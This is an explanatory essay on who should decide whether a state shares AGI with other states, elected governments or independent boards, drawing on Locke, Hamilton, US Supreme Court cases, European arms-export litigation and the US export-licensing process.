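# Who May Decide to Share AGI With Other States: Elected Governments or Independent Bodies

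## What sharing AGI means and who might decide it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A state that controls such a system, or licenses the firms that do, must decide which other states receive it and on what terms. Elected politicians could make that decision or give it to an independent body, much as many countries leave interest rates to a central bank. One argument for ruling out an independent body is that sharing AGI with another state is foreign policy, and foreign policy belongs to people who answer to voters. The strength of this argument depends on what "sharing", "foreign policy" and "answer to" mean.

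### AGI and frontier models

Researchers and companies have not agreed on a threshold for AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% with the kind of test batteries psychologists use on people. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills on unfamiliar tasks.

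A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under three others, and the result under the economic family was undetermined for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. The author alone did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration of the disagreement than a measurement of it.

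The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that the benchmark's organisers do not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI. If a statute gave some body power over sharing "AGI", whoever decided what counts as AGI would also decide when that power began.

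A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The level of capability required rises as models improve, so a lawmaker who wants a fixed threshold has to choose a proxy for capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order used training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The order was revoked in January 2025.

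The real cases of governments allowing or blocking foreign access involve frontier models and the chips that run them, not AGI. They still show which offices act, how fast and under what laws, and a government that had AGI would probably turn to the same offices and laws first. They are weaker evidence of how much it would be willing to share, because the stakes would be higher.

### Six things people call sharing

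*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides sharing into development resources, access to systems, and financial proceeds. Determining who should decide requires finer categories, because it matters whether the giver can take back what it shares and whether the recipient is a state or a customer.

| Act of sharing | Can the giver take it back? | Who usually deals with whom |
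|---|---|---|
| Handing over model weights | No | A state or its licensed firm with another state |
| Selling remote access | Yes, for future use | A firm with customers abroad |
| Pre-release access for a foreign safety institute | Yes, except for what the testers learned | A firm with a public body abroad |
| Teaching know-how | No | States, universities or firms with each other |
| Supplying chips | In part | A firm with customers abroad, often under a state licence |
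| Giving away benefits | Future gifts only | States with each other, or a firm with a fund |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer. A recipient could promise to delete the file later, but the giver would have no sure way to check that no copy survived. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first US export controls on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it from May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026. A firm can also publish weights for anyone to download, which makes the model available to every state at once, so no one decides which states receive it.

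With remote access, a customer uses a model, or the chips that run it, over a network while the owner keeps them. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) stresses that the provider can monitor, limit or revoke the service. Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for every customer on 12 June 2026 after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. After losing access, a customer still keeps the answers already received and may have used them to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation. If the provider runs the model in a data centre abroad, the host state could also seize the building or steal the weights, a risk that the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, raised about the Gulf states in a 2024 analysis of American AI exports.

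Pre-release access lets a government or tester examine a model before it goes on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside testers of the safeguards on the Claude model Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The institute is an arm of a foreign state, but it dealt with a company. Even if the company closes the testers' accounts, they will still know the weaknesses they found.

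People pass on know-how through training programmes, joint research and explanations of how developers train their models. Even cooperation on safety can reveal more than either side intends. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that joint safety research advances a rival's capabilities, exposes sensitive information or creates opportunities for harm.

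Chips are physical goods that the seller cannot recall after delivery, but a government can still try to regulate what happens to them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Under this rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if the operator starts renting large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. How much control the rule takes back depends on whether the operator obeys it.

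A state could also share what its AGI produces, such as a vaccine design or part of the profits, without transferring any AI capability. Clare and colleagues mention a global fund, and bonds that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Such gifts can still be used in diplomacy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats the distribution of AI resources and technologies as a way to draw other states into a treaty, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international body that would acquire or build AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve poorly.

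### Who could decide

"Elected officials" is a loose term for people in different positions. The elected executive is a president, or a prime minister and cabinet who govern for as long as an elected parliament supports them. Appointed officials, from a secretary of commerce down to the staff who process licences, work under the executive. Voters did not choose them, but the executive can instruct and dismiss them. A legislature writes the laws that govern all of these people, and can keep some decisions for itself.

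An independent body is a public authority whose members are unelected and whom elected officials cannot dismiss or instruct at will. Scholars call such bodies non-majoritarian. Their members usually serve fixed terms, can be removed only for cause (such as misconduct, but not an unwelcome decision), and cannot be told how to decide. Central banks are an example. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court stopped President Trump from firing one of them, Lisa Cook, without a hearing and evidence (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court*, 2026). A president can publicly demand lower interest rates, but the Federal Reserve does not have to comply.

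A body can keep some of these protections and lose others. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, serve staggered seven-year terms. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on the same day as the Cook case, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove commissioners. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution vests in the President. Commissioners still have fixed terms, but they are badly placed to refuse an instruction from a President who can dismiss them at any time.

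Chief Justice Roberts allowed for exceptions, writing that not every office Congress creates carries executive power and citing the Federal Reserve, according to Ballotpedia. A US board that ruled on AGI transfers would probably resemble the trade commission more than the Federal Reserve, in which case Congress could not shield its members from dismissal. This limit comes from the US constitution, so other countries could still create a board with that protection, but the argument against such a board, if sound, applies there too.

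At least one published design comes close to letting an independent body decide whether to share AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions in a state-run AGI project, such as whether to train a new model. The design assigns preparation for high-stakes diplomacy to a separate division.

### The argument and its first premise

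Set out in steps, the case against an independent body runs:

1. Sharing AGI with another state is foreign policy.
2. Only people answerable to voters should decide foreign policy.
3. An independent body is not answerable to voters.
4. Therefore an independent body should not decide whether to share AGI with another state.

The conclusion follows from the premises if the key terms keep the same meaning. If "foreign policy" covers everything a state does that affects other countries, premise 1 is trivially true, but premise 2 is hard to believe, because a central bank's interest rates move currencies and investment all over the world, yet few people conclude that politicians must set them. Premise 2 is much more plausible if "foreign policy" covers only choices about how to treat particular states, such as which to arm, trust or punish, but premise 1 then needs checking against each act of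 sharing. Even a sound argument would leave open whether the executive or the legislature should decide.

A government that hands the weights of an AGI system to an ally's defence ministry is making foreign policy, even in the narrow sense. The recipient is an organ of a foreign state, the system has military uses, and the government is relying on the ally remaining an ally for years, because it cannot get the weights back. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis also treats the spread of American AI as foreign policy. It sets out rival strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. The control strategy amounts to a list of states to trust, which would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but not India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates. Some of what the government needs to know is still technical rather than political. For example, whether the ministry can protect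 the weights from thieves is a question for security engineers.

Suppose a hospital abroad subscribes to the same system to read scans and draft letters to patients. This appears to be trade, because a firm is selling a customer a service that the firm can end, and no government needs to take part.

The hospital may, however, belong to the state. The model that reads scans may also be able to find vulnerabilities in military software, and for this reason Chicago Policy Review argues that ordinary commercial access can become a strategic transfer. If a whole health service relies on the system, the supplying state gains leverage over the other state because it can switch the system off. Clare and colleagues list this kind of dependence among the drawbacks of sharing for the recipient, and note that the supplying state may see it as an advantage.

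The legal boundary is also unsettled. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Its November 2026 rule departs from that advice for advanced AI chips, but a bill to give the department clearer authority over remote access had not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

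The single sale to the hospital is probably not foreign policy, but a rule about which countries' hospitals may buy probably is. Premise 1 therefore holds for transfers to governments and for rules that sort countries into groups, but it is weak for individual sales within those rules. The argument thus gives no reason against letting an independent body handle the individual sales, though this does not prove that one should.

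### What an objector would have to show

Premise 2 says that only people answerable to voters should decide foreign policy. An objector could answer it with a real case in which an unelected body makes a decision about particular foreign states and people accept that decision as legitimate, but would also have to show that sharing AGI is similar. Setting interest rates is not such a case, because it involves no choice among foreign states. The objector could instead argue that voters do better when politicians give up the decision, which is the kind of argument that theories of delegation examine. For example, a promise of access is worth little to an ally if the next government can drop it, and Chicago Policy Review expects allies to ask for protection against abrupt withdrawal.

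Premise 3 depends on what "answerable" means. If it means that voters can remove the decision-maker directly, an independent body is not answerable, but neither is any licensing officer in a commerce ministry, so the argument would forbid arrangements that its supporters accept. Roberts offers a more workable meaning in *Trump v. Slaughter*, where he writes that officials whom the President can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". With that meaning, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because protection from removal is part of what makes a body independent.

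An objector would have to show that some other link to the voters can serve the same purpose. The legislature writes the independent body's mandate and can rewrite it, and it can also keep an override, the power to reverse a particular decision. A supporter of the argument can reply that such a link has to work in time. If the legislature objects to a subscription the body has approved, the provider can cut the customer off the next morning, but an override can't bring back model weights that have already been transferred.

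## Why foreign policy is held to belong to elected officials

The second premise of the argument is that only people answerable to voters should decide foreign policy. Some of the reasons for it date from a time when the executive was usually a king, and writers used them to argue that foreign affairs belong to the executive. Defenders of democracy adopted several of these reasons and added that voters must be able to remove whoever decides. Some of the reasons are objections to an independent body, but others apply only to judges or to an assembly of several hundred people, and don't rule out a small appointed board.

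### Locke and Hamilton

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke called the power over foreign affairs the federative power. It covered war and peace, alliances, and all dealings with people outside the community. He reasoned that members of a society live under common laws, but no such laws bind the society and its neighbours, so it acts towards them as a single body.

Locke made two arguments about who should hold this power. First, a legislature can tell citizens in advance how to treat one another, but how to deal with foreigners depends on their actions and their changing plans and interests. Standing laws therefore give little direction, and a society has to rely on the "prudence and wisdom" of whoever holds the power. Second, enforcing the law at home and dealing with foreigners both draw on the strength of the whole community. Giving these powers to two people who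 could act separately would put that strength under two commands, which Locke expected to lead sooner or later to "disorder and ruin".

Locke doesn't mention voters in either argument, but both apply to an independent body. If he is right, any foreign affairs mandate that a legislature writes for such a body will either be too vague to guide anyone or quickly go out of date. Suppose a law required a board to share AGI only with "trusted allies", and one of those allies then signed a defence pact with a rival. The board could not tell from the law whether that country still counted as a trusted ally. A board that could send model weights to a state on which the government was about to impose sanctions would be a separate command, so Locke's second argument would apply to it.

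A century later, Alexander Hamilton defended the treaty clause of the draft US Constitution, under which the President makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In *Federalist, no. 75* (1788), Hamilton denied that making treaties is an executive power. He thought it was not quite a legislative power either, because treaties are contracts between sovereigns, not rules a sovereign sets for its subjects. He thought negotiation required the qualities of an executive, but the importance of treaties and their force as law required the legislature to take part.

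Hamilton considered it "utterly unsafe and improper" to give an elected President the whole power to make treaties. He argued that a hereditary king has too much at stake in his country for a foreign power to buy him easily, but a President of modest fortune who will be a private citizen again in a few years might be tempted. He also opposed giving the power to the Senate alone, because foreign governments would have less respect for a negotiator who was the Senate's servant than for the nation's constitutional representative.

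Hamilton wanted to keep the House of Representatives out of treaty-making altogether. He argued that this work required accurate knowledge of foreign politics, steady views, and "decision, secrecy and dispatch", and he did not believe that so large and changeable a body could supply them. Yet the House was the only part of the proposed government that voters would elect directly. Hamilton wanted the treaty power to go to the President, whom electors chose, and to senators, whom state legislatures chose until 1913.

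This makes his essay awkward support for premise 2. The qualities he asked for fit a good expert board at least as well as they fit a senate. But his worry about corruption applies to a board too, because members on fixed terms return to private life, and the AI companies whose exports they had judged would be obvious employers.

### Speed, secrecy, one voice and answerability

These texts and the later court cases contain four reasons for leaving foreign policy to elected officials, and these reasons do not all exclude the same institutions.

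The need for speed rules out large assemblies and, for most purposes, courts. The English case on fighter-jet parts described below lasted from December 2023 to November 2025. But a board of five people could meet within an hour. Independent agencies are often slow, largely because the law requires them to hold hearings, and a legislature that wanted a faster board could shorten the procedure.

Secrecy looks like a stronger objection, because decisions about foreign states rely on intelligence that governments can't publish. In 1948 US Supreme Court Justice Jackson wrote that judges could not sit in private to hear the executive's secrets. English judges now do something close to that. In the fighter-jet case, *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn 2025), security-cleared lawyers called special advocates took part in the hearing, and the court issued a closed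 judgment alongside the public one. If courts can handle secret material, so can a board with cleared members. But the board would have difficulty getting the material, because intelligence agencies work for the executive and may not tell an outside body everything they know.

The demand that a country speak with one voice has a stronger and a weaker version, and the weaker one requires only a single channel for communicating with other countries. Hamilton gave the weaker version in 1793, when he defended President Washington's right to declare the United States neutral in the war between France and Britain. As Teaching American History's *The Pacificus-Helvidius Debate* records, he argued that the legislature "is not the organ of intercourse" with foreign nations, meaning the channel for dealing with them. A government can use that channel to pass on a decision somebody else made, as when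 a President tells another country that the Senate has rejected a treaty. An independent body could therefore decide on AGI transfers and leave the foreign ministry to announce the results.

Under the stronger version, a state needs one policy as well as one channel. A government may want to offer access to AGI in exchange for a military base, or cut off access to punish an invasion. It can do neither if a board grants access by its own criteria. This is Locke's second argument applied to AGI, and it does rule out an independent body, at least for transfers large enough to be worth bargaining over.

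Accountability to voters is a more direct reason to exclude independent bodies. The public lives with the results of foreign policy, and the choices depend on predictions that no expert can make reliably, so the public should be able to dismiss whoever chose badly. This reason rules out both courts and boards, but it does not favour the executive over the legislature. It is also weaker where voters never learn of a decision or where the consequences arrive late. A President who shared model weights with another state could have left office long before anyone knew whether it had been a mistake.

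Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on answerability and on the strong version of the one-voice argument. Court decisions support much less than the broader claim American lawyers often cite them for, that foreign policy belongs to the President alone.

### Presidential power and the will of Congress

The most quoted of these decisions is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco region. In 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution that let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to both countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given the President too much of its power.

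The Supreme Court ruled against the company. Justice Sutherland could have relied only on the principle that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home, since Roosevelt was acting under an act of Congress. He went further and described the President as the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations, with powers that need no act of Congress. The facts are close to a decision about sharing AGI, since the government was choosing which foreign states could receive a dangerous technology. On those facts, Congress held the power and delegated it to the President.

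*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) dealt with a President who had no such authority. During the Korean War President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held the seizure unlawful. In a concurring opinion that later courts have treated as the standard test, Justice Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories:

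- The President's power is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authority of Congress.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend on circumstances.
- His power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and he then succeeds only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

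Imagine that Congress created a board to rule on AGI transfers and the President ordered a transfer that the board had refused. He would be in the third category, and would need to show that such transfers belong to him exclusively. (He might not need to go to court, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably dismiss the board's members.)

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) a President did win in the third category. A statute allowed American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this for Menachem Zivotofsky because successive Presidents had declined to recognise any state's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the President has the power to recognise foreign states and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in an official document.

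The government had claimed a broader, exclusive presidential power over diplomatic relations generally, relying on the "sole organ" passage in *Curtiss-Wright*. The Court rejected this claim, noting that *Curtiss-Wright* concerned power that Congress had given the President and that the executive remains subject to ordinary legislative checks in foreign affairs. Recognition needs a single answer because a country cannot both accept and reject a foreign government. That reason does not apply to technology exports, on which Congress has legislated since the 1790s.

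### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The closest American precedent for an independent body deciding on dealings abroad comes from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which awarded routes to airlines from the late 1930s. The President did not control its decisions on domestic routes, and airlines could challenge them in court. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority in *Chicago and Southern Air Lines v. Waterman Steamship Corp.* (1948), compared the Board in this respect to the Federal Trade Commission, which was then protected from presidential control.

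Jackson wrote that Congress had "completely inverted the usual administrative process" for foreign routes and for foreign airlines flying to the United States. The Board sent the President a copy of each application before holding a hearing, then submitted its decision to him before publishing it. The President could approve or reject the decision, whether it granted or refused the route, and could change its terms. Jackson called this degree of control unparalleled in the history of American administrative bodies.

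The case arose from a competition for air routes between the mainland United States and the Caribbean. The Board awarded a route to Chicago and Southern and turned down Waterman, a shipping company. The President had first objected to parts of the Board's wider decision and told it what to change, citing only "certain factors relating to our broad national welfare" and his special responsibilities. The Board complied, and he approved the revised version before the public saw it. Waterman went to court under a statute that allowed judicial review of "any order" of the Board except certain orders about foreign airlines.

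The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that judges could not review the order. The order was only a recommendation until the President approved it, and after that it embodied his judgment on foreign policy, which judges had neither the information nor the responsibility to second-guess. Jackson stated premise 2 most plainly when he wrote that such decisions should be made "only by those directly responsible to the people whose welfare they advance or imperil".

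As legal authority, that sentence covers less than its literal wording, which excludes any unelected board. The Court was deciding whether judges could review the order, and nobody had asked it whether Congress could have let the Board decide foreign routes by itself. The Board was subordinate to the President because Congress wrote the statute that way. Jackson also placed foreign policy with two departments of government, "Executive and Legislative", so the passage does not reserve it to the President.

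Justice Douglas, dissenting for four justices, thought the Board's work and the President's could be separated. The Board applied standards set by Congress, such as whether an airline was fit and able to run the service, while the President considered the effect on foreign relations and defence. Courts could review the Board's work without reviewing the President's, and on Douglas's reading the President's approval could not validate an order the Board had no legal power to make. He pointed out that the President's objections had not concerned the applications in dispute. The majority was therefore shielding the Board's own choice between two American companies from review, as though it were a presidential judgment on foreign affairs.

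Douglas also noted that the rule on presidential approval covered flights between two points in Alaska, between two points in Hawaii, and from New Orleans to San Juan. After the ruling, no court could review those orders either, although they had little to do with any foreign state. A law that put everything labelled "AGI sharing" under political control could easily cover ordinary sales in the same way.

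Congress later moved towards Douglas's division of labour. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 allowed the President to disapprove the Board's decisions on international routes only for reasons of foreign relations or national defence, not on economic grounds or because he preferred another airline. The Board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation, an executive department, took over its international work. For several years before that, an appointed board chose which airlines would fly abroad, and an elected President could stop it for diplomatic reasons. But the Board was choosing among airlines, usually on routes that diplomats had already negotiated, which is a smaller decision than choosing which states receive a technology.

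### Foreign commerce and Congress

The claim that only the executive may deal with foreign states also conflicts with the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Most proposals for sharing AGI involve selling something abroad, so Congress has a stronger textual claim to authority over sharing than the President does.

The US Supreme Court decided a related question in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports and exports. Six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose them in peacetime.

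The ruling gives limited support to the case for Congress, because it rests on the power to tax rather than the power over foreign commerce. The government had also argued that courts should read vague statutes broadly when they touch foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this argument for tariffs, which the framers gave to Congress alone despite their obvious effects on other countries, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. He left open how courts should treat other powers that affect foreign affairs. The Supreme Court left intact the President's power to block exports under the same act, a power that matters more for AGI than tariffs do. That power also comes from Congress, which could amend the act.

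Justice Thomas dissented, drawing on Locke. He reasoned that standing laws cannot govern external affairs, so the power to regulate foreign commerce is not part of the core legislative power, and Congress may delegate it broadly. His early examples included a 1794 law that let the President stop all ships from leaving American ports while Congress was out of session, if he thought public safety required it, and a 1795 law that let him permit otherwise banned exports of arms and military stores, a power close to modern export licensing.

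In both cases Congress held the power and chose to delegate it to the President, so the history supports delegating to an elected executive more than to an appointed board. Thomas's reasoning depends less on who receives the power. It rests on the nature of the power and on his view that nobody has a core private right to import goods, and both points would seem to hold for any recipient.

### Arms exports in three European courts

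Courts in England, Germany and the Netherlands have faced a similar question about supplying weapons, which resemble advanced AI in that the supplying state has little control over them after delivery. All have left the main decision with ministers, but they disagree about how closely others may supervise it.

The English case began with a decision about the war in Gaza. On 2 September 2024 the Secretary of State for Business and Trade suspended licences for military equipment that Israeli forces might use there. The government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and its published criteria forbid exports where there is a clear risk that the equipment will be used in serious violations of those laws. The Secretary of State made an exception for parts for the F-35 fighter jet. British firms are the only suppliers of many of these parts, including ejection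 seats, and send them to a shared pool that Israel can draw from. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off only Israel, and that stopping supplies to everyone would damage NATO and American confidence in Britain.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to declare the exception unlawful. Males and Steyn refused permission for the claim in June 2025, holding that judges could not rule on whether the exception complied with treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. They described the issue as one for the executive, "which is democratically accountable to parliament and ultimately to the electorate" (quoted in the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*). They did consider whether the minister had exceeded his statutory powers or reasoned irrationally, and found that he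 had done neither. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, gave the Court of Appeal's reasons for refusing permission to appeal in November. Al-Haq treats the case as over in *Our Legal Challenge Against the UK’s Licensing of Weapons to Israel Concludes* (2025).

The judges were relying on a less direct form of accountability than Jackson's phrase suggests. British voters do not choose ministers, who need the support of the House of Commons but do not have to be members of it. David Cameron, who was Foreign Secretary when Al-Haq started its claim, sat in the unelected House of Lords. If such indirect accountability satisfies premise 2, the premise's defenders have to explain why a board that Parliament created and could abolish is not accountable enough to voters. Their best answer is that Parliament can question a minister the same afternoon and force him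 out within days, whereas changing a board's mandate or abolishing it takes legislation.

Campaigners doubt that the chain of accountability works. In the Global Legal Action Network's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, one of the group's lawyers complains of an "accountability gap" because the courts had declined to judge the government and Parliament had failed to. A government with a parliamentary majority rarely loses votes. However, ministers announced the F-35 exception to Parliament on the day they made it, so members at least knew what they were being asked to accept.

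On 21 October 2014, the German Constitutional Court held that the constitution gives decisions on exporting weapons of war to the government and gives parliament no share in making them (2 BvE 5/11). Three Green members of the Bundestag had asked the government about reports that it had approved a sale of Leopard 2 tanks to Saudi Arabia, and it refused to answer fully. The Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee that meets in secret, handles such approvals. The court ruled that once the Council has approved an export, the government must confirm this if members ask, and must give basic facts such as the type and number of weapons and the country receiving them. The government may keep its deliberations and reasons secret, and need not discuss pending applications.

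This is a practical way to reconcile secrecy with accountability, since the discussion stays secret but secrecy ends for the essential facts once the decision is made. The timing is a problem for AGI, because parliament might learn of a transfer of model weights only after the recipient had them.

Dutch judges went furthest, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague gave the state seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations had sued and lost at first, but the appeal court found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. The Dutch government made much the same arguments about alliances and security as the British one, but the court treated the clear-risk test as a binding legal limit. The British minister, by contrast, could treat his own criteria as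 guidance and depart from them in an exceptional case.

The state appealed, and in October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that assessing the risk was the minister's task and that the appeal judges should not have substituted their own assessment for the minister's. It ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and kept the ban in force in the meantime. By then, unelected judges had kept a foreign state from receiving military parts directly from the Netherlands for about twenty months, against the wishes of an elected government.

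In the Dutch case, a test written years earlier directed foreign policy, which weakens Locke's claim that standing laws cannot do so. British ministers, however, set their criteria aside when they faced consequences the criteria had not allowed for, which supports his claim. In November 2025 the appeal court in The Hague ruled on a wider demand to end Dutch arms exports to Israel. GLAN quotes the court as finding a serious risk that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. The court still refused to order a general ban and left the choice of measures to the government.

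## Who decides an export licence

The European judges left arms exports to ministers, but ministers read few of the applications that officials decide in their name. American rules for dual-use exports (civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses) set out which officials decide at each step, how long they have and who can overrule them.

Congress passed the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The Commerce Department runs the licensing system through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which keeps the list of controlled items and issues the licences. The President appoints the Secretary of Commerce and the head of BIS with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss either at any time.

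### From the application to the President

An American company that wants to ship advanced AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre has to apply for a licence. BIS introduced this requirement for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, send it back, or refer it to other departments. *Part 750* of its export regulations, which covers applications, lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any application, though each can tell BIS not to send it certain types. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at all of these as well as terrorism, crime control and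 sanctions. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite the statute and regulation it relies on, and BIS treats no reply as no objection.

If the departments agree, BIS issues or refuses the licence and no elected official takes part. If they disagree, the case goes to a series of committees. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set out their procedure.

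| Stage | Who takes part | How they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | BIS decides or refers the case | 9 days |
| Other departments | State, Defense, Energy | Each makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair, a Commerce appointee, decides after hearing the others | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
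| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the same departments | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four department heads | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | Alone | None |

The time limits add up to 90 days, and BIS must settle an application or refer it to the President within that period. The President is the only elected official in the process, and a case reaches him only if a department head loses a vote among cabinet colleagues and appeals in writing.

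Commerce chairs all three committees. It has only one of the four votes on the upper two, but as chair of the lowest, the Operating Committee, it can decide against the other departments. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* allows a majority vote on the Operating Committee for a few subjects, including emerging technology. If Commerce had classed an AI system as an emerging technology, the other three departments could outvote it there. The four departments can also tie. For decisions about its lists of foreign end users, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends a case up to the next level if no majority forms in time.

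In the 2023 fiscal year BIS handled 37,943 applications, more than 100 a day. It took an average of 38 days per application and refused 2 per cent, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). No President could decide so many cases personally. The system satisfies premise 2 only in Chief Justice Roberts's looser sense, in which officials are answerable because the President can dismiss them.

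Some applications require diplomacy. BIS will sometimes approve an export only if the recipient's government promises that the buyer will use it properly. The State Department then asks for the promise, and the 90-day clock stops while it waits. The clock also stops when an agreement obliges the United States to consult another government before approving a licence. An independent board would need the same help from diplomats.

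The President's power to instruct and dismiss officials does not guarantee that the system works as the rules describe. In August 2026 a business group complained that some cases had waited more than a year. According to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former BIS employees blamed the bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, saying he was screening every application himself for fear of a wrong decision. Applicants cannot sue to enforce the 90-day limit in Clinton's order, because the order states that it creates no such rights.

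In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department, Defense and State had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify after bombshell report* (The Blaze, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed officials, that President Trump had approved action against chip diversion three times since May and Commerce had not carried it out. A Commerce spokeswoman denied part of the account. Days later, BIS issued the rule that covers the Malaysian servers and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. If the Axios account is right, Commerce delayed an elected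 President's decision for about six months, even though he could have dismissed the secretary at any time.

### What courts and Congress can check

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before making them final, and it usually lets anyone harmed by a decision ask a court whether the agency acted reasonably. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the export-control system from nearly all of these provisions, except in certain penalty proceedings.

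If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it gives the applicant written notice and 20 days to respond. Once the refusal is final, the company has 45 days to appeal within the bureau. BIS must give its specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. A former chair of the Operating Committee writes for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that companies learn the outcome of a dispute but not what concerns the other departments raised.

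Courts still have a small role. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing company challenged its place on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. The federal appeals court in Washington considered only whether Commerce had exceeded its powers by breaking a clear and specific command in the statute, and thought the company unlikely to succeed. A judge applying that test would not consider whether an AGI transfer was wise, or even whether the reasons for it made sense.

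Congress receives information about the system but does not vote on licences. Commerce and State must notify committees 30 days before licensing certain exports to countries the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism, and the President must explain any proposed change to the export regulations to one committee in each house.

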